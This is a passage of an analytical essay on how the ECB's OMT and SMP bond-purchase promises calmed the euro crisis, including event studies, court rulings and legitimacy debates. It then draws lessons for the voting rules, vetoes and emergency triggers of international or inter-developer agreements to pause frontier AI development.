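The shares cover the SMP and OMT together. They fit poorly with Draghi's justification for OMT, which was mainly the fear of a euro exit. But the estimate of exit risk depends on a single company in each country, and the categories overlap because a country that might leave the euro is also more likely to default. The segmentation share may also include the effect of investors hoping to sell to the ECB at a good price, not just the repair of a broken market.

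### Did the purchases matter?

The ECB spent more than €200 billion under the SMP, so economists can check whether the purchases themselves lowered yields. *Cheap Talk and the Efficacy of the ECB's Securities Market Programme* (De Pooter, DeSimone and colleagues, 2015), a Federal Reserve study, found large effects from the announcements but little effect from the purchases.

When the ECB announced the SMP on 10 May 2010, the ten-year spread fell by 67 basis points in Spain and 46 in Italy, although investors did not expect the ECB to buy either country's bonds, and at first it bought none. When it extended the programme to them in August 2011, their yields fell by less, about 38 and 36 basis points. De Pooter and colleagues also found that yields fell after traders reported heavy ECB buying, even in weeks when the ECB had bought nothing, and concluded that the SMP worked through confidence.

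The comparison between 2010 and 2011 is weaker than it looks, because governments had announced their €500 billion package only hours before the SMP. Some of the fall in yields in May 2010 was probably a response to that package. Eser and Schwaab, whom Havlik and colleagues cite, also estimated that purchases lowered yields, by about three basis points for every 0.1% of a country's debt that the ECB bought. Still, the SMP's purchases did not prevent a second panic, while the fall in yields after the OMT announcement lasted without any purchases.

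### Spanish news before and after the speech

If the pledge stopped a panic, bad news about one country should have done less damage to others afterwards. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2015) tested this in *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility*, using the price of insurance against default by 14 European governments in the year before Draghi's speech and the year after.

One study identified the ten days in each year when the price of insuring Spanish debt moved furthest from what the European average predicted, and matched them with news reports about Spain. In the year before the speech, bad Spanish news also raised the price of insuring Italian, French, Belgian and Austrian debt, with the largest effect in Italy. It had no significant effect that year on countries with their own currencies, such as Britain and Denmark. In the year after the speech, it did not significantly raise the price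 for any other euro country.

Saka and colleagues also counted the days on which prices jumped in almost all of those five euro countries at once, by more than the European average could explain. They found many such days before the speech but only three after it, two of them just before the ECB launched OMT.

Saka and colleagues reject the explanation that Spanish news gave investors a reason to look harder at Italy's finances. Investors would have had the same reason after the speech, when Italy's finances were not much better, yet the spillovers stopped. This supports De Grauwe's theory of self-fulfilling panic. But the spillovers would also have stopped if investors had concluded that the ECB would cover their losses. Saka and colleagues think the conditions attached to OMT rule this out, which assumes that investors expected the ECB to enforce those conditions.

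### Why an unused promise can work

Suppose a government can repay its debts as long as it can refinance them. Its bonds are worth €100 each if investors stay calm, but only €70 if so many investors sell that the government cannot refinance. A rescue fund offers to buy the bonds at €95.

An investor who sells now gets €95. An investor who keeps the bond will have €100 if the fund can stop the panic and €70 if it cannot. If *q* is the probability that the fund fails, the bond is worth on average:

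100 × (1 − *q*) + 70 × *q* = 100 − 30*q*

Selling is better if *q* is above one-sixth, or about 17%. Investors may therefore sell even when the fund has enough money to be more likely than not to succeed.

A central bank that can buy every bond on offer reduces *q* to zero. Each investor is then better off keeping the bond, even if everyone else sells, so nobody sells and the central bank buys nothing.

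The governments' funds were less convincing because they had a fixed size, too small for Italy and Spain together, and because using them required many separate approvals. Suppose a fund has enough money, but 16 other governments must approve a rescue, and each is 98% likely to do so independently of the others. The chance that all 16 approve is 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or about 72%, so *q* is 28% and investors sell. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but a unanimity rule can weaken a promise even if no government uses its veto.

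OMT depended on the same approvals, and according to De Pooter and colleagues, most people who followed the ECB also saw serious legal obstacles to using it. Investors trusted it anyway, perhaps because they thought no government would dare to refuse approval.

A central bank's promise to buy government bonds costs it little only if the government is solvent. If the government could repay only €70 per bond, every investor would sell to the central bank at €95, and the bank would lose €25 on each one. Scharpf thinks that a commitment like OMT in early 2010 would have ended the Greek crisis. It might have stopped the panic, but if Greece was insolvent, it would also have moved much of the eventual loss from private investors to the ECB.

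### What the calm was worth

Share prices in the euro area rose by about 13% around the OMT announcements and 4% around the SMP announcements, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Shares in companies outside the financial sector gained around 12% on the OMT dates, so investors seem to have expected a stronger economy as well as gains for banks that owned Italian and Spanish bonds.

Across both programmes, euro area shares gained €769 billion in value, and the bonds of the five crisis countries gained €280 billion. Banks owned about a third of those bonds, so some of the bond gains also appear in bank share prices. Without this double counting, the total is about €955 billion.

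Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the cost to taxpayers in the stronger countries at no more than €275 billion. This upper limit assumes that government bonds rose in value only because investors expected those taxpayers to cover any losses. If they rose instead because the ECB stopped a panic, the cost could be zero. Both figures are based on how investors reacted within a few days, and the €275 billion leaves out any extra debt that governments might take on later because borrowing became cheaper.

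### Other reasons for the calm

Governments also acted in 2012. The ESM opened in October and soon lent Spain about €41 billion for its banks. Work began on the common banking supervisor, which took over in November 2014. In the summer, some German politicians openly discussed a Greek exit from the euro, but Merkel decided to keep Greece in. She visited Athens in October, and in late November the euro governments eased the terms of Greece's loans and agreed to resume payments.

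The ESM and the decisions on Greece cannot explain the fall in yields on the day of Draghi's speech, because the ESM was not yet open and the decisions on Greece came later still. They better explain why yields stayed low. If Greece had left the euro in the autumn of 2012, investors would have had good reason to test the ECB's promise. Event studies of a few summer days cannot show how much the ECB and the governments each contributed to keeping yields low over the following two years.

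Mody (2014), in *Did the German court do Europe a favour?*, attributes much of the fall in spreads to the easier terms that official lenders gave Greece, Ireland and Portugal from July 2011, which in effect meant that private creditors would be repaid first. Mody accepts that this was not enough for Italy and Spain, which needed OMT. The ECB's promise to rank equally with private creditors if there were losses also fits this explanation, so part of OMT's effect may have come from that promise as well as from the programme's unlimited size.

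### The pandemic as a second test

In early 2020 the euro countries faced another shock, and spreads began to rise. By then the ESM and OMT both existed, but no government wanted to use them, and Bruegel called OMT the "nuclear option". Havlik and colleagues explain that potential borrowers feared losing control over their own policies if they accepted the ESM's conditions, which OMT also required.

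On 12 March 2020 the ECB added €120 billion to its existing bond purchases, and its president, Christine Lagarde, said it was "not here to close spreads". Investors were disappointed and spreads rose further. Six days later the ECB launched a separate €750 billion programme, the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP), which gave it more freedom to concentrate purchases on the countries under most pressure.

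EU governments responded too. In April 2020, finance ministers agreed on €540 billion of loans and guarantees. On 18 May, France and Germany proposed a recovery fund financed by common EU borrowing. All 27 leaders agreed on a €750 billion version 64 days later.

Havlik and colleagues measured how the spreads of ten euro countries changed on the days of these announcements, compared with other days in the same month. They adjusted for economic news and for investors' general willingness to take risks.

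| Type of announcement | Average change in ten-year spreads |
|---|---|
| Launch and first expansion of the PEPP | Down 6.9 basis points |
| EU loans, guarantees and recovery fund | Down 0.6 basis points (not statistically significant) |
| Relaxation of EU budget rules | Up 3.8 basis points (weakly significant) |

The European Central Bank's Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP) lowered Italy's spread by about 17 basis points. Italy was the only country where the EU's financial support had even a weakly significant effect.

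This supports the view that investors were relying on the ECB, but the comparison is biased in the ECB's favour. The PEPP result comes from only two announcements, and the first surprised investors near the height of the panic. Most of the EU measures came after spreads had peaked, when there was less fear to relieve. The recovery fund also took shape in public over two months, so investors could adjust their expectations gradually. It was meant to pay for the recovery, while the PEPP was meant to steady bond markets within days.

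The PEPP also complicates the argument about unlimited promises, because the ECB announced a limit of €750 billion. But the Governing Council could raise the limit by majority vote, and did so in June and again in December, to €1,850 billion. Raising the EFSF's limit, by contrast, had taken 17 ratifications. A limit seems to do less harm if the institution that set it can raise it quickly.

### The court cases

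OMT also faced a long legal challenge in Germany. The complainants included Peter Gauweiler, a member of parliament from Merkel's Bavarian sister party. In December 2012 the Bundesbank sent the Federal Constitutional Court a detailed critique of the ECB's plan. In a decision dated 14 January 2014, the judges said they thought OMT broke EU law, but for the first time in the court's history they asked the EU's Court of Justice for its view before ruling.

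In Mody's account, the judges reasoned that the ECB's job was monetary policy for the whole euro area. OMT would lower interest rates for selected countries, which they regarded as economic policy and so a matter for governments. They also thought it got round the ban on central bank lending to governments, and that losses on the bonds could create a fiscal union that no parliament had approved. Following the Bundesbank, they doubted that anyone could divide a spread into "a rational and an irrational part".

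Krishnamurthy and colleagues later showed that the fall in yields could be roughly divided by cause, but their results do not clearly help either side. The ECB could cite the large share attributed to market segmentation as evidence that markets were not working properly, while its critics could cite how little of the fall came from reduced fear of a euro exit.

In June 2015, the EU court ruled in *Gauweiler* that OMT was lawful, although Mody had expected it to share many of the German judges' concerns. The court classed the programme as monetary policy because its purpose was to make the ECB's interest rate work across the euro area, and it accepted that such a policy could have economic side effects. But it required safeguards to prevent purchases in the market from having the same effect as purchases directly from a government. To keep investors from buying new bonds with the certainty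 that the ECB would then buy them, the ECB had to let some time pass after a bond was issued and could not announce its purchases in advance.

In June 2016, almost four years after Draghi's speech, the German court accepted this and dismissed the complaints. It listed the conditions under which the Bundesbank could take part in OMT, including that the ECB must limit the volume of purchases from the outset.

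OMT calmed investors because they were confident that the ECB would buy as much as necessary, but the courts approved the programme on the understanding that investors could not be completely sure of this. The ECB can set a limit without announcing it, and OMT's terms already restrict which bonds it can buy. Even so, a government in a future crisis could challenge the amount of ECB purchases in court, just when investors need to trust the ECB.

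### Who gave the ECB this power?

Critics also objected that unelected officials had taken decisions that should belong to parliaments. The economists John Cochrane, Luis Garicano and Klaus Masuch argue in their book *Crisis Cycle* (quoted in Silicon Continent's *The hidden costs of modern monetary policy*) that transfers of wealth are politically sensitive and usually a matter for elected officials. Shared losses on OMT bonds would have been such a transfer.

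Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy if citizens can influence and remove it, and output legitimacy if its policies solve problems and share the costs fairly. The ECB has almost no input legitimacy, because it is independent of voters by design. On output, Scharpf credits it with stopping the attacks on government bonds after critics had called the governments' rescue loans "too little and too late". But he thinks citizens of the borrowing countries bore almost all the costs of saving the euro, through unemployment, spending cuts and lower wages.

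Scharpf does not think the finance ministers had a much better claim to decide than the ECB. German voters can authorise their government to make sacrifices for Germany, but not to impose cuts on Portugal. Portuguese citizens could vote out neither the German finance minister nor the president of the ECB. Unanimity protected taxpayers in the lending countries, but he considers a borrowing government's consent close to worthless when the alternative was bankruptcy.

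His criticism therefore applies to the whole rescue system. OMT's requirement of an ESM programme partly addresses the objection for German taxpayers, but it does little for people in the borrowing country, who would have had to accept the lenders' conditions to get the ECB's help.

### Weaker pressure to reform

The ECB may also have made the next crisis more likely. Cochrane, Garicano and Masuch (2025) argue in *How the euro can break from its crisis cycle* that ECB rescues have weakened the discipline the no-bailout clause was meant to enforce. With each crisis, the ECB intervened on a larger scale and with fewer conditions. Investors now expect it to step in whenever spreads rise, so governments face less pressure to save and reform.

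They blame governments and EU institutions for failing to make reforms between crises that would have kept the ECB from having to step in again. Banks, for example, still hold large amounts of government debt. This criticism does not extend to the ECB's emergency actions.

Slides for *Crisis Cycle* (Cochrane, Garicano and Masuch, 2026) compare OMT with the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), which the ECB announced in July 2022. Both are offers to buy the bonds of countries under pressure, with no limit set in advance, and the ECB has used neither. But the TPI does not require an ESM programme, and the Governing Council alone decides which countries qualify. On this account, OMT was one of the ECB's more careful interventions, and the trouble came when the ECB stopped requiring a programme that governments had to approve.

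In their chapter in *Europe* (Bordo, Cochrane and Garicano, 2025), Cochrane and Garicano cite two policies as evidence that governments feel less urgency: an Italian scheme that paid 110% of the cost of energy-saving home improvements, and a Spanish pension reform that increased the long-term deficit. In later slides, Garicano (2026) points to France, where politicians on both the left and the right now consider ECB action on government debt acceptable. Jordan Bardella, a leader of the French right, has argued that with public debt near 116% of GDP, discussing the ECB is unavoidable.

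These examples fit the theory, but they do not show that the ECB caused the borrowing. France and Germany broke the EU's deficit rules in 2003, before the ECB had bought any government bonds, and governments have since had to pay for a pandemic and an energy crisis. Commenting on the book in *Crisis Cycles*, Codogno (2025) asks whether the ECB should have stood aside, and what would have happened if it had. He also points out that Greece, a euro member, did default in 2012, when it imposed losses on its bondholders. The threat of default had therefore not disappeared completely when the ECB made its promise.

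Cochrane and Garicano want a European fiscal institution to take over rescues from the ECB. It would be larger and more powerful than the ESM and would decide by majority vote so that it could act quickly. But if governments created it by amending the ESM treaty, the amendment could stall, like the much smaller one that Italy has not ratified.

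## What does the case suggest for AI agreements between developers or states?

Some governments and AI companies want to be able to slow or pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A developer that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, so a lasting pause would probably need an agreement among several developers or their governments. Like the euro governments, they would have to decide who must consent to each step. Most current agreements and proposals don't specify this, and the two most detailed give vetoes to their most powerful members.

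### How current agreements and proposals would decide

Nine heads of state or government and nine company leaders signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes France, Japan, Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to work on common methods for testing models and sharing warnings. Developers also promised mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. But the text contains no voting rule and does not specify when a developer must use those mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

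Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to create a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Xinhua does not report him proposing a decision rule in either speech.

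American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Each promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta signed, although they want to develop AI at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Both camps could sign because the accord required little of either, much as the euro leaders could all accept the leverage vehicles of 2011.

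In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say who should decide when to use the tools.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlined legislation for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the government to be able to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. A law would bind every American developer whether or not it agreed, so the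 deciding votes would be in Congress. The proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes into much more detail and drafts a full treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs (the computing jobs that create or improve a model) that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that applies the limits. The table shows who would have to agree to what.

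| Decision under the draft treaty | Who must agree | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| New policy or a budget | The US and China | No change |
| A training run of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| An urgent change to a limit | The head of the technical body alone | The old limit stays |
| Keeping that change after 30 days | The US and China | The old limit returns |
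| An order to pause a training run | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it | The run continues |

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and nine democracies would be founding members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so either the United States alone or any four founders together could block them. The paper describes the plan as work in progress and many of its details as likely to be wrong.

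In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues expect little progress until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want governments to prepare draft treaties and emergency powers before then.

This work barely mentions the euro crisis. Chatham House's case studies are the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. A second research note, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), mentions the ESM once, as evidence that the Netherlands is willing to join an organisation with weighted voting. Any lessons from the euro area are therefore analogies, and they are useful only if they hold despite some large differences between a rescue fund and an AI agreement.

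### What does a veto protect?

The euro rescue funds could not lend unless their members agreed, so a veto protected the creditors' money. In an AI agreement, the effect of a veto depends on what the members are voting on. Any one member can keep development going if starting a pause requires unanimity, or keep a pause in place if lifting it does. In December 2025, the EU changed the default for its freeze on Russian assets so that Hungary could no longer release the money just by refusing to renew the freeze.

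The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of veto. American and Chinese inspectors can each stop a medium-sized training run by withholding approval. But if the head of the technical body lowers a limit after finding that smaller runs are dangerous, either government can restore the old limit thirty days later by refusing to confirm the new one, even if nothing has become safer. The drafters could have kept the lower limit in place until both governments voted to remove it, but then one official could impose a lasting restriction on two great powers, and both might refuse to sign.

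An unchanged limit can also become weaker over time, as happened to the euro governments with the EFSF in 2011. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If that continued for two years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes nine times as much computing today. If a council could not agree to lower the limit, the capability it allowed would keep rising. Their draft agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research into better methods, which is harder to police than large data centres.

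A veto over lifting a pause also makes the pause harder to start, because a government that needs its rival's consent to resume work will hesitate to stop. An automatic end date makes starting easier, but the pause may then expire while the danger remains.

### Five developers and one vote

Suppose five developers have agreed to vote on a pause whenever tests suggest that a new kind of model is dangerous. Each votes to pause with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is a false alarm. They judge independently.

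Under unanimity, the chance of a pause when the danger is real is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If four votes are enough, the developers also pause when exactly one of them disagrees. There are five ways for that to happen, so the chance rises to:

0.8<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2 ≈ 74%

| Votes needed to pause | Pause if the danger is real | Pause if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
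| All five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three | 94% | 6% |
| Two | 99% | 26% |
| Any one | Over 99.9% | 67% |

A unanimity rule almost never produces a needless pause, but it also fails to produce a pause in two out of three cases where the danger is real. Requiring four votes out of five instead of all five more than doubles the chance of stopping in time and adds less than one percentage point of false alarms. The same percentages apply to votes on lifting a pause. If each developer votes to resume with probability 0.8 when resuming is safe and 0.2 when it is not, a unanimity rule lifts only 33% of pauses that should end and 0.03% of those that should not.

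The best voting threshold for a pause depends on how much harm a missed danger and a needless pause would each do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, ignoring a real danger does 100 units of harm, and a needless pause does 1. The average harm is about 6.7 units under unanimity, 2.6 if four votes are enough, 0.3 if two are enough and 0.6 if any one developer can start a pause, so two votes is the best rule. If a needless pause does as much harm as a missed danger, the best threshold is four votes. Unanimity is best only if a needless pause does more than about seven times as much harm as a missed danger.

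Real developers would not judge independently. They use similar tests, read the same research and might all overlook the same problem. If they always vote alike, every voting rule produces a pause in 80% of cases with a real danger and 20% of cases without one. If they vote alike half the time and independently otherwise, a unanimity rule catches 56% of real dangers, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A rule that lets any one developer trigger a pause catches 90%, with a false alarm rate of 44%. As their judgements overlap more, the voting rule matters less and the quality of their shared evidence matters more.

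The developers might not vote honestly either. The developer in the lead has the most to lose from stopping, while one far behind may welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. If one of the five never votes to pause, a unanimity rule never produces a pause, and a four-vote rule catches only 41% of real dangers. The euro governments' votes also reflected domestic politics, as the Slovak party SaS showed in 2011.

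### How the stakes differ

A euro government that refused to pay for a rescue saved money, but it gained nothing if the currency collapsed. A developer that refuses to pause may gain a great deal, because it can overtake the ones that stop. In the game of chicken, a player does better to give way if the other side will not. But a developer that is sure its rival will keep training may do better by training too. That makes the problem closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to cheat whatever the other does.

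The temptation depends on what the players believe. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so a government that agreed with them would see nothing to gain from winning the race. Amodei believes careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. On that view, stopping while others continue is dangerous in itself.

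Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. The euro governments could see whether a payment had arrived, but nobody outside a data centre can easily tell what its chips are computing. A fast vote to pause would achieve little if members could not check that the others had stopped. Scher and colleagues propose to track AI chips and give inspectors physical access to them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

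Euro leaders could also see the effects of delay in bond yields, which moved every day. There is no comparable market price that rises as AI becomes more dangerous. Investors may even bid up a company's shares because its new model is unusually powerful. Incident reports could provide some of the missing information, and Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for such reports. But a report describes something that has already gone wrong, while a yield also reflects what investors fear will happen. Yields were imperfect too, since they gave little warning before the crisis.

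Without such a signal, governments may wait for a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make coordination more attractive. The weekend of 7–10 May 2010 supports the point about timelines but gives less support to the one about vetoes, because Germany still held out for a design it could accept. In October 2011, the Slovak party SaS still refused its votes despite heavy market pressure.

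Relying on a crisis is also riskier with AI. Governments could later ease the terms of Greece's loans, although they could not give people back the years they had spent unemployed. Money may not help at all after some AI accidents. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy. The case for letting fewer votes start a pause is stronger when harm is more likely to be permanent. An unnecessary short pause is easier to reverse, but a long one would delay useful products and medical research.

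Competition law is a further obstacle to a pause agreed between companies, though not to one agreed between governments, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back output. The EU treaty that contains the no-bailout clause also prohibits company agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, but developers could not be certain that a court would accept a pause on those grounds. US antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors. A pause required by law would avoid most of this risk, so developers that want to slow down may prefer legislation to a private deal.

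### Starting without every party

An AI agreement could take effect before everyone joined, as the EFSF and the ESM did under their 90% rules. That would work well for measures such as testing models or reporting accidents, which, like the Fiscal Compact, are useful even if some countries stay out.

One party's refusal could do more damage to an AI pause than it did to the Greek loans. When Slovakia withdrew, the loans lost about 1% of their funding. If four leading developers stop and the fifth continues, the four may lose the whole benefit of the pause, because frontier development continues without them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

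An entry threshold for a pause should measure the ability to build frontier AI, such as a country's share of advanced chips, rather than the number of signatures. It would have to be high enough that the pause could not start without the United States and China, just as the ESM could not open without Germany. Smaller countries could join later, and members could offer them incentives. Euro countries, for example, had to ratify the Fiscal Compact to qualify for new ESM loans. In Forethought's plan, countries that stop training frontier models receive cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, while the others lose AI-related trade. Such incentives would matter little to a country that expected to win the AI race on its own.

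### Emergency votes with an outside trigger

The ESM can approve an urgent loan with 85% of the votes if the Commission and the ECB find that the euro area is in danger. Requiring this outside finding is meant to stop a majority from declaring an emergency whenever it wants to outvote another member. An AI agreement could give a similar role to a scientific panel or a group of national safety institutes. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving those institutes formal crisis duties and having governments define in advance what would trigger emergency powers.

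A rule allowing emergency majority votes could not help a council made up only of the United States and China, because a majority of two members is both of them. The rule would matter only after they had admitted other members, who would probably have to accept that the two could still block a decision.

Evidence is the harder problem. The Commission and the ECB could watch bond markets for themselves, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data about what AI models can do and how they fail. The developers with the most to lose from a pause would therefore control much of the evidence needed to start one. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, which could reduce this dependence. Even well-informed officials might hesitate to declare an emergency, because doing so can itself cause alarm.

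A deadline, instead of a finding, can trigger a lower voting threshold. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation in which the United States had most of the influence, required American support plus another 12.5% of the votes for important decisions. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European backing, according to Forethought. A holdout could therefore delay a decision but not block it permanently. In an AI agreement, much would depend on whether training continued during the 60 days. If it did, a developer could vote no and use the time to finish its model. If training stopped, a mistaken warning would delay everyone by two months.

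### Delegating power in advance

The ECB could act in 2012 because governments had given it a mandate and independence long before the crisis, it decided by majority vote, and it could create the money it needed. No AI institution combines these advantages. A safety institute that orders a pause has to rely on the developer to obey or on a government to enforce the order. Within one country that may be enough, because a national regulator can rely on courts and police. An international body would need the cooperation of the state whose companies it ordered to pause.

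Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately. But the Executive Council appoints the head and decides by consensus, so either government could leave the post empty. Either could also veto the technical body's other decisions.

Forethought's project would have more direct means. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in its data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock a model. These measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half of the computing capacity, from taking over the project. But a switch that any founder can use alone makes a shutdown over a false alarm more likely. If each of the nine had a 20% chance of reacting to a false alarm, as in the earlier example, someone would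 shut the project down in 87% of such cases.

The most serious objection is that governments would have to give up control before they knew how the body would use it. The ECB is a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because Germany might well have insisted on a veto if governments had known in 1992 that the bank would one day offer to buy Spanish debt without a preset limit. By contrast, the United States and China would know what they were giving up if they created a body that could halt their leading developers.

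### Agreeing on the action beforehand

Preparation saved time in the euro area, both for the first Greek loans and through the capital that the ESM's members promised in advance. An AI equivalent would be a written plan that takes effect when a specified event occurs. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest ready-made treaties with agreed "red lines", and procedures for shutting down models. The Paris Call's signatories have already promised the shutdown mechanisms, so they could start by agreeing on which events would oblige a developer to use them.

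Amodei's waiting period needs even less agreement in a crisis, because development stops for a fixed time at a fixed point and a developer does not have to persuade its rivals that anything is wrong. Someone would still have to judge whether a new model was "much stronger" than the last, and developers could try to stay just below that threshold.

But governments also break rules they made in calmer times, as France and Germany did with the EU's deficit limits in 2003. People are tempted to break or reinterpret a rule when following it requires a large sacrifice, and that is when a pause on AI would be needed. A plan fixed in advance can also be poorly suited to the actual danger. For example, a limit on training would not stop a model already in use.

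The ECB's unused offer to buy government bonds is a poor guide to what advance promises about AI could achieve. The offer worked by calming investors, whose fear was part of the danger. Announcing how governments would respond to a fault in an AI system will not remove the fault. A credible threat to shut down data centres might deter a developer from breaking the rules, but only if the developer expected to be caught.

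### The case for vetoes

Unanimity would help greatly in forming a new agreement, because states are more willing to join when nobody can outvote them. Forethought's overview also links unanimity to better compliance, since every member has accepted each decision. It notes that unanimity is more common in small organisations and those that deal with security, and a pact between a few AI powers would be both small and concerned with security. However, it cites a survey in which people who worked at international organisations thought consensus rules made the organisations worse at solving problems. The overview is informal and draws heavily on conversations with language models, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

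A relevant example is the International Seabed Authority, which governments created to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining. Developing countries apparently refused weighted voting, and the United States stayed out. The United States or China could likewise stay out of an AI agreement, because neither is likely to let other countries halt its most important technology companies. A pause would not hold for long if either stayed out, so an agreement that lets other countries outvote them may be worse than one they can block.

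This argument supports a veto only for members the agreement cannot do without, as the ESM could not do without Germany. A country with no leading developer and few advanced chips would therefore not need a veto over starting a pause, but it would still face the risks. If votes in an AI agreement follow computing power, most of the world will have no say over whether development continues. People in the borrowing countries had a similar complaint about the euro rescues. At the Barbados summit where Guterres made his appeal, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua).

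A government's reluctance may also matter more than its veto, as with Germany and the first Greek loans. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. As long as it lacks that incentive, a better voting rule will not produce a pause. If that changes, the two governments will probably still demand vetoes, and the most useful thing left to negotiate will be what happens to a training run while they disagree.
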